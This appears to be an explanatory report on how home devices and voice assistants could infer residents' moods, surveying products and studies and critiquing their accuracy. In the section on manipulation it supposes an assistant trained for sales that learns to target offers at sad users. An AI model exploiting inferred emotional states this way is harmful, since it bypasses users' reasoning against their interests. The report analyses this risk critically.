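# Inferring Mental States from Household Sensor Data, and the Risk of Manipulation

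## What home devices record and what can be inferred from it

Household sensor data are the records that devices in a home make of the people in it, including sound, images, movement, the use of appliances and the way a body reflects radio waves. Voice assistants also keep an interaction log, the stored history of what people asked for, said, typed or did. Companies collect most of this data for ordinary purposes, such as answering a question or switching on a lamp. The same records also allow mental-state inference, which means estimating from outward signs what a person feels, believes, wants or intends. For example, a smart speaker has to process a person's voice to take a request for music, and the voice carries some information about that person's mood.

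The worry is that someone who can tell when another person is lonely or worn out may find that person easier to influence, and people are often both at home. Whether the worry is justified depends on how accurate guesses about a person's state are, and on whether an accurate guess makes it easier to change what that person does. Researchers have mostly studied these two questions separately.

### Devices now on sale

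On 28 October 2026, Amazon announced a new range of devices with many of the sensors a home is likely to contain. One is a loudspeaker, the Echo Studio with Home Camera. *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera* (Kerns, 2026) lists four microphones and a 13-megapixel camera, through which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, can view the room. Amazon (2026) gives mild examples: a person holds up a board game and Alexa explains the rules, or a box of cereal and Alexa helps to reorder it. The owner can also view the room from a phone while away.

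Amazon's bedside clock, Echo Time, has no camera. Once the owner turns the function on, it uses inaudible ultrasound to sense the breathing of whoever is in bed, according to Popa (2026), in *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see*. A children's version has sleep schedules that parents control, according to Steele (2026), in *Amazon's Echo Time is a $200 camera-free smart clock*. The small Echo Dot speaker connects to lights, locks and thermostats. It can also tell people apart by voice and sense the room's temperature and whether anyone is present, according to Schock (2026), in *Neuer Echo Dot und Echo Studio mit Kamera*, which cites Amazon's press release. The Echo Show 16, a large display that was on pre-order in October, has a wide-angle camera and night vision. Amazon says its photo frame picks pictures by "faces, time, and sentiment". Sentiment here seems to be a property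 of the pictures, not the mood of the person looking at them.

Apple's rival product, HomeView, is a 7-inch screen on a speaker base that went on sale on 13 November 2026 (MacRumors, *HomeView Launch Kicks Off as First Orders Reach Customers*, 2026). Apple states that HomeView recognises up to six people by face and shows simpler information to someone across the room than to someone close by, so it must estimate distance as well as identity. When a user pairs it with a suitable iPhone, it can also draw on that person's messages and calendar. The messages are probably more useful than the camera for inferring a person's state of mind, because a text to a sister may explain why someone looks tired.

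*Here’s how HomeView’s facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026) reports that, according to what Apple told the writer John Gruber, the system recognizes a person only if they have their own registered device, which must be on the home's Wi-Fi and recently unlocked. It therefore can't identify a guest, or a child without a phone or tablet, even when they are in front of the camera. Apple has also added microphones to its television box, according to MacRumors' *Welcome Home* (2026), and developed a set of accessories with LG Electronics and Schneider Electric, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Apple Home Collection' With Cameras, Lock, Thermostats and More* (2026).

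*Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the Google Home Speaker and Nest range received another round of updates to Gemini, Google's assistant, in late November 2026. A more relevant change came in July, when Google began to extend Gemini Live, a mode for open-ended spoken conversation, to its first-generation speakers and displays, according to *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live* (Morgan, 2026). The microphones in those older devices are unchanged, but what people say to them may well change, and ten minutes of talk about a bad day leaves a far richer log than a request for an egg timer.

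Simpler devices record less but run all day. A motion sensor records when a warm body crosses its field of view, and a door sensor records when a magnet moves away from a switch. A sleep mat under the mattress detects movement, breathing and heartbeat as changes in pressure. Televisions can log what is on and when, and many also sample the picture so that the maker can identify the programme. Most household robots are vacuum cleaners, which map the floor with a laser or camera as they move.

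Apple and Google are reportedly working on devices that would collect more, though neither company had announced any of these devices or functions at the time of the reports. *Apple's next HomeView could debut as soon as next year* (Burkhardt, 2026) relays a Bloomberg newsletter's account of a HomeView on a robotic arm. *Apple is reportedly building a smart home camera that won't record video* (Tate, 2026) describes a camera that would analyse activity without keeping footage, and *Apple's Own Home Security Camera Still Coming Next Year* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that Apple's own camera is due in 2027. *Your Apple HomeView could be used as a security camera* (Morgan, 2026) reports that new code suggests HomeView itself might also serve as a security camera. *Google smart home hub leak reveals larger screen and built-in camera* (Wilmot, 2026) covers a leak from July.

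### From signal to action

A sensor produces a signal, software extracts features from it, a model uses them to estimate someone's state, and the assistant acts on the estimate.

The Echo Time clock already runs the whole sequence for sleep. Its signal is an ultrasonic echo, which shifts slightly with every breath as the sleeper's chest rises and falls by a few millimetres. The rhythm of these shifts gives the feature, a breathing pattern. When the clock estimates from this pattern that its owner is in lighter sleep, it rings within 10 to 60 minutes of the set time.

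Suppose instead that a system tries to infer the mood of Anna, an invented resident, from one evening's data. The door sensor logs her arrival at 18:40. She asks the kitchen speaker to cancel a restaurant booking and says little else. The television is on from 19:00 to 23:00. At 01:10, the bedside clock still detects breathing typical of someone awake.

Software can compute the pitch and loudness of Anna's voice, how fast she spoke and how long she paused, and it can transcribe what she said. The other devices record a dropped plan, four hours of television and a bedtime two hours later than usual. None of these signals measures mood directly, but a model might combine them into a single estimate, such as a 70 per cent probability of low mood. The assistant could then dim the lights, suggest a playlist, ask whether she would like to ring her brother, or show her an offer.

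Another person is the most likely to misuse the raw signal. Whoever controls the account can look into the room through the camera, and so can an intruder with the password. Popa reports that Amazon fits its devices with a button that turns off the microphones and any camera, and an indicator that shows when a camera is streaming to the cloud. The indicator covers only streaming, and a chip inside the speaker can extract features without sending video out of the house.

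Features appeal more to companies than to burglars, because they look harmless and take up almost no space. A firm that gathered a year of bedtimes to set alarms could keep them in a small file and later find another use for them. Once a model has turned the features into an estimate, the company has a label that it could use to sort customers or pass to an advertiser, and a wrong label can harm Anna as much as a right one. Only audits can establish which labels companies actually produce.

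Software can harm people without anyone intending it. If developers train an assistant to increase sales, and sad people buy more, training will favour offers to sad people.

The four steps are also a simplification. Some models take in sound and produce speech directly, and they may respond differently to a flat voice without producing a label like "low mood". An engineer who searched the stored data for that label would find nothing, even though the assistant's behaviour would depend on how Anna sounds.

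### Kinds of mental state, and how to check a guess

"Mood" and "emotion" are often used loosely, and some of the things that a system might infer are much easier to verify than others.

| What the system infers | Household example | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, a short reaction | Anna swears at a smoking pan | Her own report moments later, or an observer's label |
| Mood, a longer-lasting state | She drops plans and sleeps badly for a fortnight | Repeated questionnaires, or a clinical diagnosis |
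| Intention | She asks about train times and a cat-sitter | Whether she travels |
| Lasting trait | Her alarm, laundry and shopping keep the same hours all year | A personality questionnaire, or people who know her |
| Vulnerability | Her widowed father shops from the television at three in the morning | Nothing direct |

The last column concerns ground truth, the measure researchers use to check an inference. They have a good one for sleep, because they can compare the bedside device's report with brain waves recorded overnight in a laboratory, but they have no comparable instrument for sadness.

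Anna knows best what emotion she felt, but asking her at once interrupts the feeling, and asking her the next morning relies on her memory. An observer can label a recording without disturbing her, but can only label her expression. A system that agrees with observers nine times in ten has learned to recognize what looks like anger to strangers, which is not the same as detecting anger.

Moods last long enough for researchers to measure them with slower methods, such as questionnaires. Common depression questionnaires cover the previous two weeks, which suits the condition but gives only one score. A home device might produce fourteen nightly estimates in that time, and a single score can't show which of them were wrong. Lasting traits are easier still to measure repeatedly, but questionnaires record how people describe themselves, and some people describe themselves too favorably.

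What a person later does is an imperfect check on a guess about their intentions. If an assistant infers that Anna intends to take a train and she doesn't board it, the inference may still have been right, because she may have changed her mind. The assistant may also have changed the outcome by acting on its guess, perhaps by mentioning a rail strike.

Vulnerability is the hardest of these to infer. It is any lasting trait or passing condition that makes a person easier to influence against their own interest. Calling Anna's father vulnerable at three in the morning therefore means claiming that he would give in to pressure more easily then than at noon. Testing that claim directly would require putting him under pressure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, points out that experimenters cannot justify causing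 participants real harm. Researchers can instead use proxies such as bereavement, debt or age, but these also apply to many people who are very hard to fool.

Another, more mundane difficulty is determining whose data the system holds. Anna lives with her partner, Tom, and he may have watched the four hours of television.

Even a well-tested detector can mislead when the base rate, the share of people or moments in which the state is present, is low. Suppose Anna's mood is low on 50 evenings in every 1,000, and a detector catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. It flags 40 of the 50 low evenings and 190 of the other 950. Her mood is low on only 40 of the 230 flagged evenings, about 17 per cent, so an assistant that consoled her after every flag would be wrong about five times out of six.

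### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses facts and reasons that the person is free to examine. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Coercion, unlike manipulation, forcibly restricts a person's choices, while a nudge changes only how the choices appear.

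They also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person.

Suppose the assistant estimates a 70 per cent chance that Anna's mood is low and suggests a quiet playlist. This is persuasion in a minimal sense, since the aim is to get her to press play. She can see the suggestion, judge it and freely ignore it. It is less innocent if the streaming service secretly favours that playlist because sad listeners stay longer. The definition of persuasion also fits music a little awkwardly, because a song that lifts Anna's mood without changing what she believes or does influences her but does not count as persuasion.

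Now suppose the assistant offers her a $60 blanket because she is sad. Even if the blanket is excellent and the price fair, the offer is manipulative if the system chose that moment because sadness makes her scrutinize offers less. The process harm occurs even if she declines. One way to test such an offer is to imagine the assistant telling her the reason for it: "You sound sad, and sad people spend more." If the offer would then fail, it depended on her not knowing the reason. Amazon's cereal example easily passes this test because the customer starts the exchange by holding up the box.

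The word "deliberately" makes the definition hard to apply. A ranking system that learned from sales figures has no purpose in the ordinary sense, and its developers may never have thought about sadness, so on a strict reading the definition doesn't cover the blanket offer. A better reading considers what the company's staff know. If they know that offers cluster on customers' worst evenings, or could easily find out, then leaving the system alone is a deliberate choice. This reading only makes a practical difference if someone outside the company can measure the clustering.

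In the third case, Tom holds the account for the speaker and the front-door lock. He reads in the interaction log that Anna asked about divorce lawyers, and tells her that he will lock her out if she asks again. This is coercion, because the threat works by taking an option away while leaving her reasoning intact. No model had to infer anything, because the log recorded her question in plain words. Accuracy hardly matters for such a threat, since Tom could also have threatened her if the system had wrongly marked her as restless on the nights he was away. If he had instead used the sleep records to pick the evening when she was most exhausted, and then sweetly asked her to co-sign a loan, he would have been manipulating her without threatening her.

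## Field studies in lived-in homes

In May and June 2023, a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, recorded something close to Anna's invented evening in twenty real homes. They wanted to know whether cheap household sensors reveal anything about a person's emotional state that a phone and a fitness band miss (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Harnessing Home IoT for Self-tracking Emotional Wellbeing*).

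Each participant lived alone and took part for 30 days. The team put ten sensors in each home. Vibration sensors counted uses of the refrigerator, washing machine, vacuum cleaner and a chair, and contact sensors counted uses of the microwave and the front door. A motion sensor detected movement at the desk, a mat in the bed measured sleep, and two sensors logged light, temperature and humidity. None of the ten recorded sound or pictures. A phone app recorded call time and message counts, and a wristband counted steps.

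For ground truth, a smart display prompted participants at least six times a day to report how they had felt over the previous hour or two. The seven questions covered depression, anxiety, stress, valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how calm or excited the person was). The team classed each day as higher or lower risk on each measure. They fitted one statistical model to the phone and wristband data alone, and a second to those data plus the home sensor data.

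They judged the models by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model used the measured features, such as hours of sleep, and a starting level for each participant, since some people feel low more often than others whatever they do at home. They therefore report two versions of R². Marginal R² is the share accounted for by the features alone, and conditional R² is the share accounted for by the features and starting levels together.

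| Measure | Marginal R², phone and wristband only | Marginal R², home sensors added | Conditional R², phone and wristband only | Conditional R², home sensors added | Significantly better fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Anxiety | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Stress | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Valence | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.57 | No |
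| Arousal | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.58 | No |

The home sensors raised the marginal R² for depression from 0.02, with only calls, messages and steps, to 0.43. The conditional R², which also counts each participant's starting level, rose less, from 0.56 to 0.68. Nearly all of that 0.56 came from knowing which participant a day belonged to. Part of what the sensors explained was probably the difference between gloomy and cheerful people, which the starting levels had already covered.

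The sensors did not significantly improve the models of valence or arousal, possibly because the team worked with daily figures, in which a party and an argument on the same day can cancel each other out.

Short sleep was the most believable signal. Each extra hour of sleep was associated with about 19 per cent lower odds of a high-depression day and 28 per cent lower odds of a high-anxiety day. Temperature had a larger coefficient but is harder to believe, because the study ran from 8 May to 13 June, when Korean homes warm up and students sit exams. Several participants mentioned exams when they explained their bad days. Temperature may have simply tracked the exam timetable, in which case it would be no use for predicting bad days in November.

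Koh and colleagues suspect a seasonal effect. They found no significant weekly trend in the mood scores, which is some evidence against one, although trends that rose for some people and fell for others would cancel out. Temperature was among the three strongest correlates for 12 of the 20 participants. Distress rose with temperature in seven of those 12 and fell with it in the other five.

The larger limitation is that all these figures measure how well a model fits the days it was built from. With eleven home features and only twenty people, a model can easily fit the differences between them by chance. The team's significance test allows for the extra features, but it uses the same twenty people. Koh and colleagues write that home data could be "a reliable predictor" of emotional risk, but their analysis doesn't show this because they never tested the model on days or people it hadn't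 already used. The participants were also 25 on average, and all spent at least five waking hours a day at home. A retired couple or a family with small children might produce quite different data.

### Differences between individuals

Correlations for individual participants may matter more than the averages. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1. Participant 16 used her refrigerator less on distressed days (r = −0.61). She described spending 4 June in bed, ordering takeaway and hardly opening the refrigerator. Participant 17 used his refrigerator more on distressed days (r = 0.43). He said that good food lifts his spirits, and wondered whether he ate more under stress without noticing. Participant 6's washing machine ran more when he was stressed, but only because he exercises to cope and then has clothes to wash.

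Some of these patterns are surely due to chance. Over 30 days, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.36 to pass the usual significance test. If eleven features were unrelated to mood and to each other, at least one would still pass in roughly four people out of ten. Participant 16's correlation easily passes, but Participant 5's strongest was only −0.22. The interviews help separate real habits from coincidences, but people can usually think of a reason for a pattern they see in their own data.

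If a company trained a model on participant 17's home and installed it in participant 16's, the model would score her day in bed as a calm one, because it had learned that frequent refrigerator use means stress. Koh and colleagues call this a conditional shift, meaning that the same behaviour goes with different states in different people. Training on both homes' data wouldn't help much, since the opposite patterns would partly cancel out.

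A system could instead learn each household separately. It would then need some measure of how the resident felt, and few customers would answer a speaker's questions about their mood six times a day for a month. The trained system would work only in that home and only while the resident's habits lasted, so a new job or a diet could make it unreliable. The need for separate training makes it harder to build one detector of low mood and sell it everywhere, but it offers less protection against a company that already holds years of someone's interaction log. Such a company could learn from purchases rather than mood labels, though Koh and colleagues did not test this.

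The ten participants with the more irregular routines reported more depression, anxiety and stress than the ten with steadier ones. This pattern doesn't depend on the direction of a habit. It might help a system pick out people who are struggling, but it can't show which evenings are bad for them.

At the end of the month, participants explored their own data on a laptop and rated again, on a seven-point scale, how acceptable they found each type of data collection. The median rating rose from 5 to 6 for sleep and from 4 to 5.5 for indoor movement. No other rating changed significantly. Participant 10 had felt watched by the motion sensor until he saw that it "only showed whether I moved or not". Participant 3 thought the number of times he opened the refrigerator "wouldn't really say anything about me".

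Participant 8 had doubted that anyone needed his sleep data. He became more comfortable sharing it once he saw that it tracked his mental health, although that link is also what makes the data sensitive. He was sharing it with university researchers who showed him the results for his own benefit, so his comfort is not a good guide to how he would feel about sharing it with an advertiser. The study also had no comparison group that lived with the sensors without seeing the charts, so it can't show whether seeing them made participants more comfortable.

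### Tests on new people

A stricter test than Koh's trains a model on everyone except one person, predicts that person's state, and repeats this for each participant. *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students* (2026) studied students rather than homes, but its results are a useful comparison. Using activity, location, audio and sleep data, its model classified unseen students correctly 64.2 per cent of the time for depression and 61.7 per cent for stress. A model given only the students' own survey answers from the previous week did better, at 68.5 and 66.3 per cent, and a model given both kinds of data reached 73.1 and 71.8 per cent.

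The nearest equivalent in homes concerns social isolation. Ray, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multiple Clinical Outcomes Related to Functional Recovery and Social Isolation*, used data from 18 older people in the Toronto area who were recovering from a leg or pelvic fracture or a hip replacement. Each had a motion sensor, a sleep mat, a smartwatch and a phone for up to eight weeks. Every two weeks they completed a questionnaire on social isolation, two questionnaires on joint pain and function, and two physical tests.

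The isolation scores had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so a program that always guessed the average would have a mean squared error of about 15. In the leave-one-person-out test, none of the conventional models beat that. Linear regression scored 23.3, and the best of them, a tree-based model, about 16. Some of the neural networks did far better. A model called NODE reached 4.6, with a typical miss of about one point. (The paper's abstract leads with an error of 3.96, which belongs to a test of standing up from a chair.)

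When NODE predicted isolation by itself, its error was 12.8, only a little better than guessing. The error fell to 4.6 when the model was trained on all five outcomes together. Ray and colleagues argue that isolation and mobility go together, and people who took longer to stand up and walk a few metres did tend to be more isolated (r = −0.43). That moderate correlation seems a weak basis for cutting the error by almost two-thirds in someone whose data the model has never used. Two other neural networks also did well, so the result may be real, but 18 people are too few to settle it. The model may also mostly estimate how well someone walks, and its isolation estimates may follow from that.

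Ray and colleagues ran a second test in which they held out whole weeks instead of people. The errors were even smaller, but a model could do well on this test by recognising whose data it was. Participants answered the questionnaire once a fortnight, and the team copied each score to all 14 days before it. When they held out one week of a fortnight, the other week usually stayed in the training data with the same score.

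Small samples can produce even more impressive results. Nejadshamsi, Karami and colleagues (2025) report 87.5 per cent accuracy in *Development and Feasibility Study of HOPE Model for Prediction of Depression*, using Wi-Fi signals, which fluctuate as a person moves about a home. The system ran for six months, and participants didn't have to wear a device. But two of the six participants dropped out, and only one of the remaining four had depressive symptoms, so always answering "not depressed" would have been right for three of the four. The team also tried 240 combinations of methods and reported the best, which favours combinations that did well by chance.

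Nejadshamsi and colleagues describe training the model on three people and testing it on the fourth. When the fourth was the one depressed participant, the training data contained no depressed person, so it's unclear how the model could have learned to recognise her. They present the work as a feasibility study, and it shows that Wi-Fi sensing can run in an older person's home for half a year, but it provides very little evidence about whether such sensing can detect depression.

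For loneliness, the evidence is broader but not much stronger. *Sensor-Based Technologies for the Detection of Unwanted Loneliness in Older Adults* (Párraga Vico, Morcillo Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies. In one of the better tests in actual homes, a model combined motion and door sensor data with computer and phone use for 30 people, and explained 35 per cent of the variation in loneliness scores on data it had not used. Another system reached 86 per cent with bed and environmental sensors. The reviewers caution that most of the highest figures come from small samples in controlled or partly controlled settings. Studies typically had fewer than 100 participants and did not check their results on an outside group.

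They also distinguish loneliness, which is a feeling, from social isolation, which is a lack of contact. The two correlate only modestly. A door sensor can count how often Anna's father goes out, but he may come home from a full day of errands and still feel lonely.

### Voice assistants followed for months

Voice assistants record speech, which probably reveals more about a person than data from a refrigerator door sensor. Long-term studies of voice assistants have mostly focused on detecting cognitive decline, a condition that could make someone easier to influence.

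Fraser and Komeili (2021), in *Measuring Cognitive Status from Speech in a Smart Home Environment*, describe early pilots in which older people with mild cognitive impairment, a subtle decline that can precede dementia, paused more and spoke in shorter stretches when talking to an assistant. Fraser and Komeili argue for comparing people with their own past rather than with a population average. A home device is well suited to this because it can learn how someone normally talks before any decline begins.

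Qi, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Longitudinal Speech Sessions via Voice Assistant Systems for Early Detection*, followed 35 people with an average age of 72 for 18 months. Every three months, participants did 18 set tasks through Alexa, such as naming as many animals as possible in a minute or counting backwards from 20. The study used a standard clinical test as ground truth, and 20 of the 35 scored below its cut-off for impairment at the first session.

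The team scored the models by F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards catching true cases and penalises false alarms. From single sessions, the models averaged 58.6 using the sound of the voice and 62.1 using the words. Adding each person's earlier sessions raised the averages to 71.2 and 75.1.

History appears to help a good deal, but the test may exaggerate how much. Qi and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each in turn, but they don't say whether they kept all of one person's sessions in the same part. If they didn't, a model could score well by matching a voice to a label it already had, and extra sessions would make the match easier. Answers to "name words beginning with F" are also very different from what people ordinarily say to a smart speaker.

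Fraser and Komeili asked a simpler question, whether a person who speaks to the device on two consecutive days will get scores that agree. In 2021 they knew of no study that had checked, and sessions three months apart can't answer it. An assistant whose estimates swing from one day to the next would be a poor guide to anyone's state, even if the estimates were right on average.

In *Interacting with Alexa*, Senette (2026) followed one Italian woman with Down syndrome at home for nine months, using her Alexa interaction log, audio recordings and field notes. In most months the woman spoke to the device about 600 to 850 times, mostly to play music, and she used it most between six and seven in the evening. She also wished it good morning and good night and asked how it was. Senette classed 565 of the logged exchanges as social conversation, and these happened mainly when the woman was alone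 with the device.

Anyone who read the Alexa log would learn the device owner's routine and roughly when she had company. But Senette counted only observable behaviour and declined to infer emotional states from the log. Even these counts needed care, because the owner's relatives also used the device. This worried the owner, who called it "my Alexa" and thought they might change its preferences.

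The study also contains a rare observation of influence in a home. Alexa reminded the participant by name to do things such as put on her glasses before going out, and she completed the task after 1,280 of 1,350 prompts. She took her medication after all 270 reminders, whereas her caregiver estimated that she had taken it about half the time before. The prompts were helpful, and the people around her wanted her to follow them. The evidence also comes from one person, and the only baseline is her caregiver's recollection. Still, the device got her to act without estimating her mood, and a familiar voice at the right time may have been enough to do so.

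### Shared homes

Koh and colleagues chose people who lived alone, partly to avoid having to work out who had opened the refrigerator. If participants 16 and 17 had shared a flat, his stress-eating could have masked her loss of appetite. In most of the other home studies, participants also lived alone or the sensor data was hard to attribute to one person. Párraga Vico and colleagues note that motion sensors cannot identify anyone. A second person in the bed also disturbs a sleep sensor.

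Chen, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning*, cite a survey of 46 studies of health monitoring in smart homes. The survey found no clinical study using ambient sensors (fixed in the home rather than worn) that had dedicated validation in realistic shared homes. One earlier team discarded all its data from two-person households.

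Chen and colleagues study how to assign each sensor event to the right resident. Older methods often judged events one at a time and lost track of residents who had stopped triggering sensors. If Anna is asleep in the bedroom and Tom is cooking, such a method may lose track of Anna's location and record her as switching on the stove. The new method keeps a running history for every resident and treats each assignment as the next decision in a sequence. It learns to make these decisions from recordings already labelled with who did what.

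Chen and colleagues' method beat the earlier methods by a substantial margin on three public datasets, and it did especially well when residents triggered sensors at the same time. It also gave better estimates of how long each person spent on an activity in a simulated health-monitoring task. But ordinary homes don't come with labelled recordings, and Chen and colleagues say the method's robustness in real deployments still needs testing. One of the datasets, *MuRAL* (2025), comes from a research apartment with 23 ambient sensors, plus ceiling cameras and microphones that recorded the common areas.

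When sensor data doesn't show which resident set off an event, general knowledge about how people live can only partly fill the gap. *TRACE* (2026) tested a language model on recordings from real two-person homes with this problem. The model was given the shared sensor events and some background on each resident's habits, and had to judge which explanation was more plausible for each person. This reasoning works best when residents have distinct routines, and is likely to fail when someone breaks a habit because something is wrong.

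Cameras and microphones avoid some of this difficulty because face or voice recognition can distinguish Tom from Anna, though only as reliably as the recognition works. When people share rooms, a voice assistant can therefore reveal more about each person than a motion sensor can.

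## Laboratory tests of emotion recognition from faces, voices and radio signals

The studies in homes mostly measured movement, sleep and appliance use. Researchers testing whether software can read emotion from a face or a voice usually work with recordings instead, because they can run dozens of models on the same clips. The models' scores range from under 25 to over 90 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as the right answer.

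In *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence*, a 2020 report for the Partnership on AI, Greene distinguishes several tasks that often go by the same name. Software may try to detect an outward expression such as a smile, the emotion a person means to convey, the emotion an observer would attribute to them, or what they actually feel. Suppose Anna has had a miserable day, but when her mother rings, she says brightly that everything is fine. A system that labels her "cheerful" is right about the first three but wrong about what she feels. Researchers nearly always test one of the first three, because actors and listeners can easily supply those labels.

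### Faces

A camera frame is a grid of brightness and colour values. Software finds the face in it, marks points such as the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the picture so that all faces line up. Older systems then estimate action units, which are numbered muscle movements from a coding scheme that psychologists use. Unit 12 is the raising of the lip corners, and unit 4 is the lowering of the brows. Newer systems instead use a neural network to turn the picture into a long list of numbers. In both cases, a final step converts the result into a probability for each label on a fixed list, typically happy, sad, angry, afraid, surprised, disgusted and neutral. The system has to pick from that list even if the person is only squinting at a recipe.

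*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, raises three objections to inferring emotions from facial movements. First, people who feel the same emotion often don't make the same face, so a system that looks for scowls will miss a lot of anger. Second, people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, which the system will mistake for anger. Third, the link between expression and emotion changes with the situation and the culture, so a system that works in one place may fail in another. *Suspect AI* (2020) describes the second problem as the lack of any unique mapping between a set of facial movements and an emotion.

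*Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (2021) cites a meta-analysis that found low correlations, some around 0.13, between textbook facial expressions and what people felt. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in feeling.

Other researchers think these critics have tested too crude a theory, with too few emotions, and relied too much on posed photographs. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used a neural network to label 16 kinds of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each kind appeared more often in particular settings, such as weddings or sports events, and about 70 per cent of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This consistency is hard to explain if facial expressions are arbitrary local habits.

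But the network had learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, so it reproduced how those raters interpret a face. The settings also don't establish what people felt. Smiles at a wedding are evidence of how people behave at weddings, but some of the smiling guests are probably bored.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a pattern can be very clear across six million videos and still be a poor guide to one person's emotions. *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* calls the task "underdetermined" because people normally combine the information in a face with the voice, the situation and what they know of the person. Barrett's argument is therefore strongest against software that uses only the face, and weaker against an assistant that can also see the smoking pan and has a year of Anna's requests on file.

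It also matters less to a company that only wants to sell something. If a slack expression predicts that people will buy blankets, the company can use that expression without knowing what they feel.

### Voices, acted and spontaneous

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. Software cuts this stream into slices of a few hundredths of a second and computes each slice's pitch, its loudness and how its energy is spread between low and high frequencies. It can also measure jitter, the small variation in pitch from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. Most current systems supplement or replace these measurements with features computed by a neural network trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. Many also transcribe the words and feed the text to a language model.

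In *MEDUSA*, Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models on various mixes of audio and text features, using some mixes more than once, and then trained a final layer to weigh the models' answers. Their system won the 2025 challenge in recognising emotion from natural speech, which 93 research teams entered, according to the organisers' summary, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. Each system had to give podcast clips one of eight labels: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust or neutral.

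The winner scored 43.2 per cent on accuracy and 43.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion. The organisers' baseline reached 32.9, and the best later result in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) is 44.0. The previous edition's test set was balanced across emotions, according to *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024). If the 2025 edition's was too, random guessing would score about 12.5. The best systems therefore do far better than chance but are still wrong more than half the time.

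Even this result may overstate the systems' accuracy. At least five listeners labelled each clip, and the organisers left a clip out of the test if the listeners couldn't agree, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). Listeners often disagreed. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues count about 20,000 clips without a consensus in the material the organisers gave the teams. Most of what Anna says on an ordinary evening is probably ambiguous in the same way.

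Emotion recognition systems score much higher on acted speech. For *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) assembled 35 collections of emotional speech, 28 of them acted. In most of the acted collections, performers read a script, often repeating one sentence in every emotion, and each recording is labelled with the emotion the director asked for. Some collections have only one or two speakers.

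*Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) reports that emotion2vec+, a widely used emotion model, had an average macro-F1 of 66.7 on 21 mostly acted collections and 23.5 on podcast clips. Part of the gap arises because the model's developers had trained it on 17 of the 21 collections. On the other four, it did about as well as the team's own model, which had trained on none of them. A vendor could truthfully advertise the score of 66.7, but a customer who used the product in a kitchen would get performance closer to 23.5.

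### The voice or the words

Bellver-Soler and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose audio language models, which take sound and a written question and reply in text, use the sound of a voice. These models get most of their answer from the words. The best one without special training, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored 31.1 on the podcast clips and still scored 26.1 when given only the transcript. On 17 collections in which the words gave no clue to the emotion, the best such model scored 28.1, against 41.9 for the team's own system.

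A company that deletes its customers' recordings but keeps the transcripts therefore still has most of the information a model like this needs.

The models' probabilities were worse than their labels. Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with the split in listeners' votes. All six untrained audio language models did worse than a program that ignored the audio and always gave the overall frequency of each emotion. If an assistant built on one of them estimated a 70 per cent chance that Anna was sad, that figure would mean very little. But these six are small models that anyone can download, and larger commercial ones may be better calibrated.

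The team's own model is smaller still and much faster. It takes questions in plain text and answers 20 of them about a clip in 13 milliseconds, so a company could screen every utterance for any state it chose. The team tested it on eight emotion words it had not been trained on. Given one clip with the emotion and one without, it ranked them correctly about 71 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. But when it had to name the emotion in a clip by choosing from a list that included the new words, it almost never picked them.

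*Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the household case. In an online study, 49 people talked to three voice assistants about trips, stories and fortune-telling. One assistant was quick and warm, one was flat and slow, and one sounded irritable, took nine seconds to answer and had a broken-up voice. After each conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire, and the team used their answers as ground truth to label the experience good, neutral or bad. In bad conversations, people spoke more quietly, with more jitter and less steady pitch. From such features, a model identified the correct label about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

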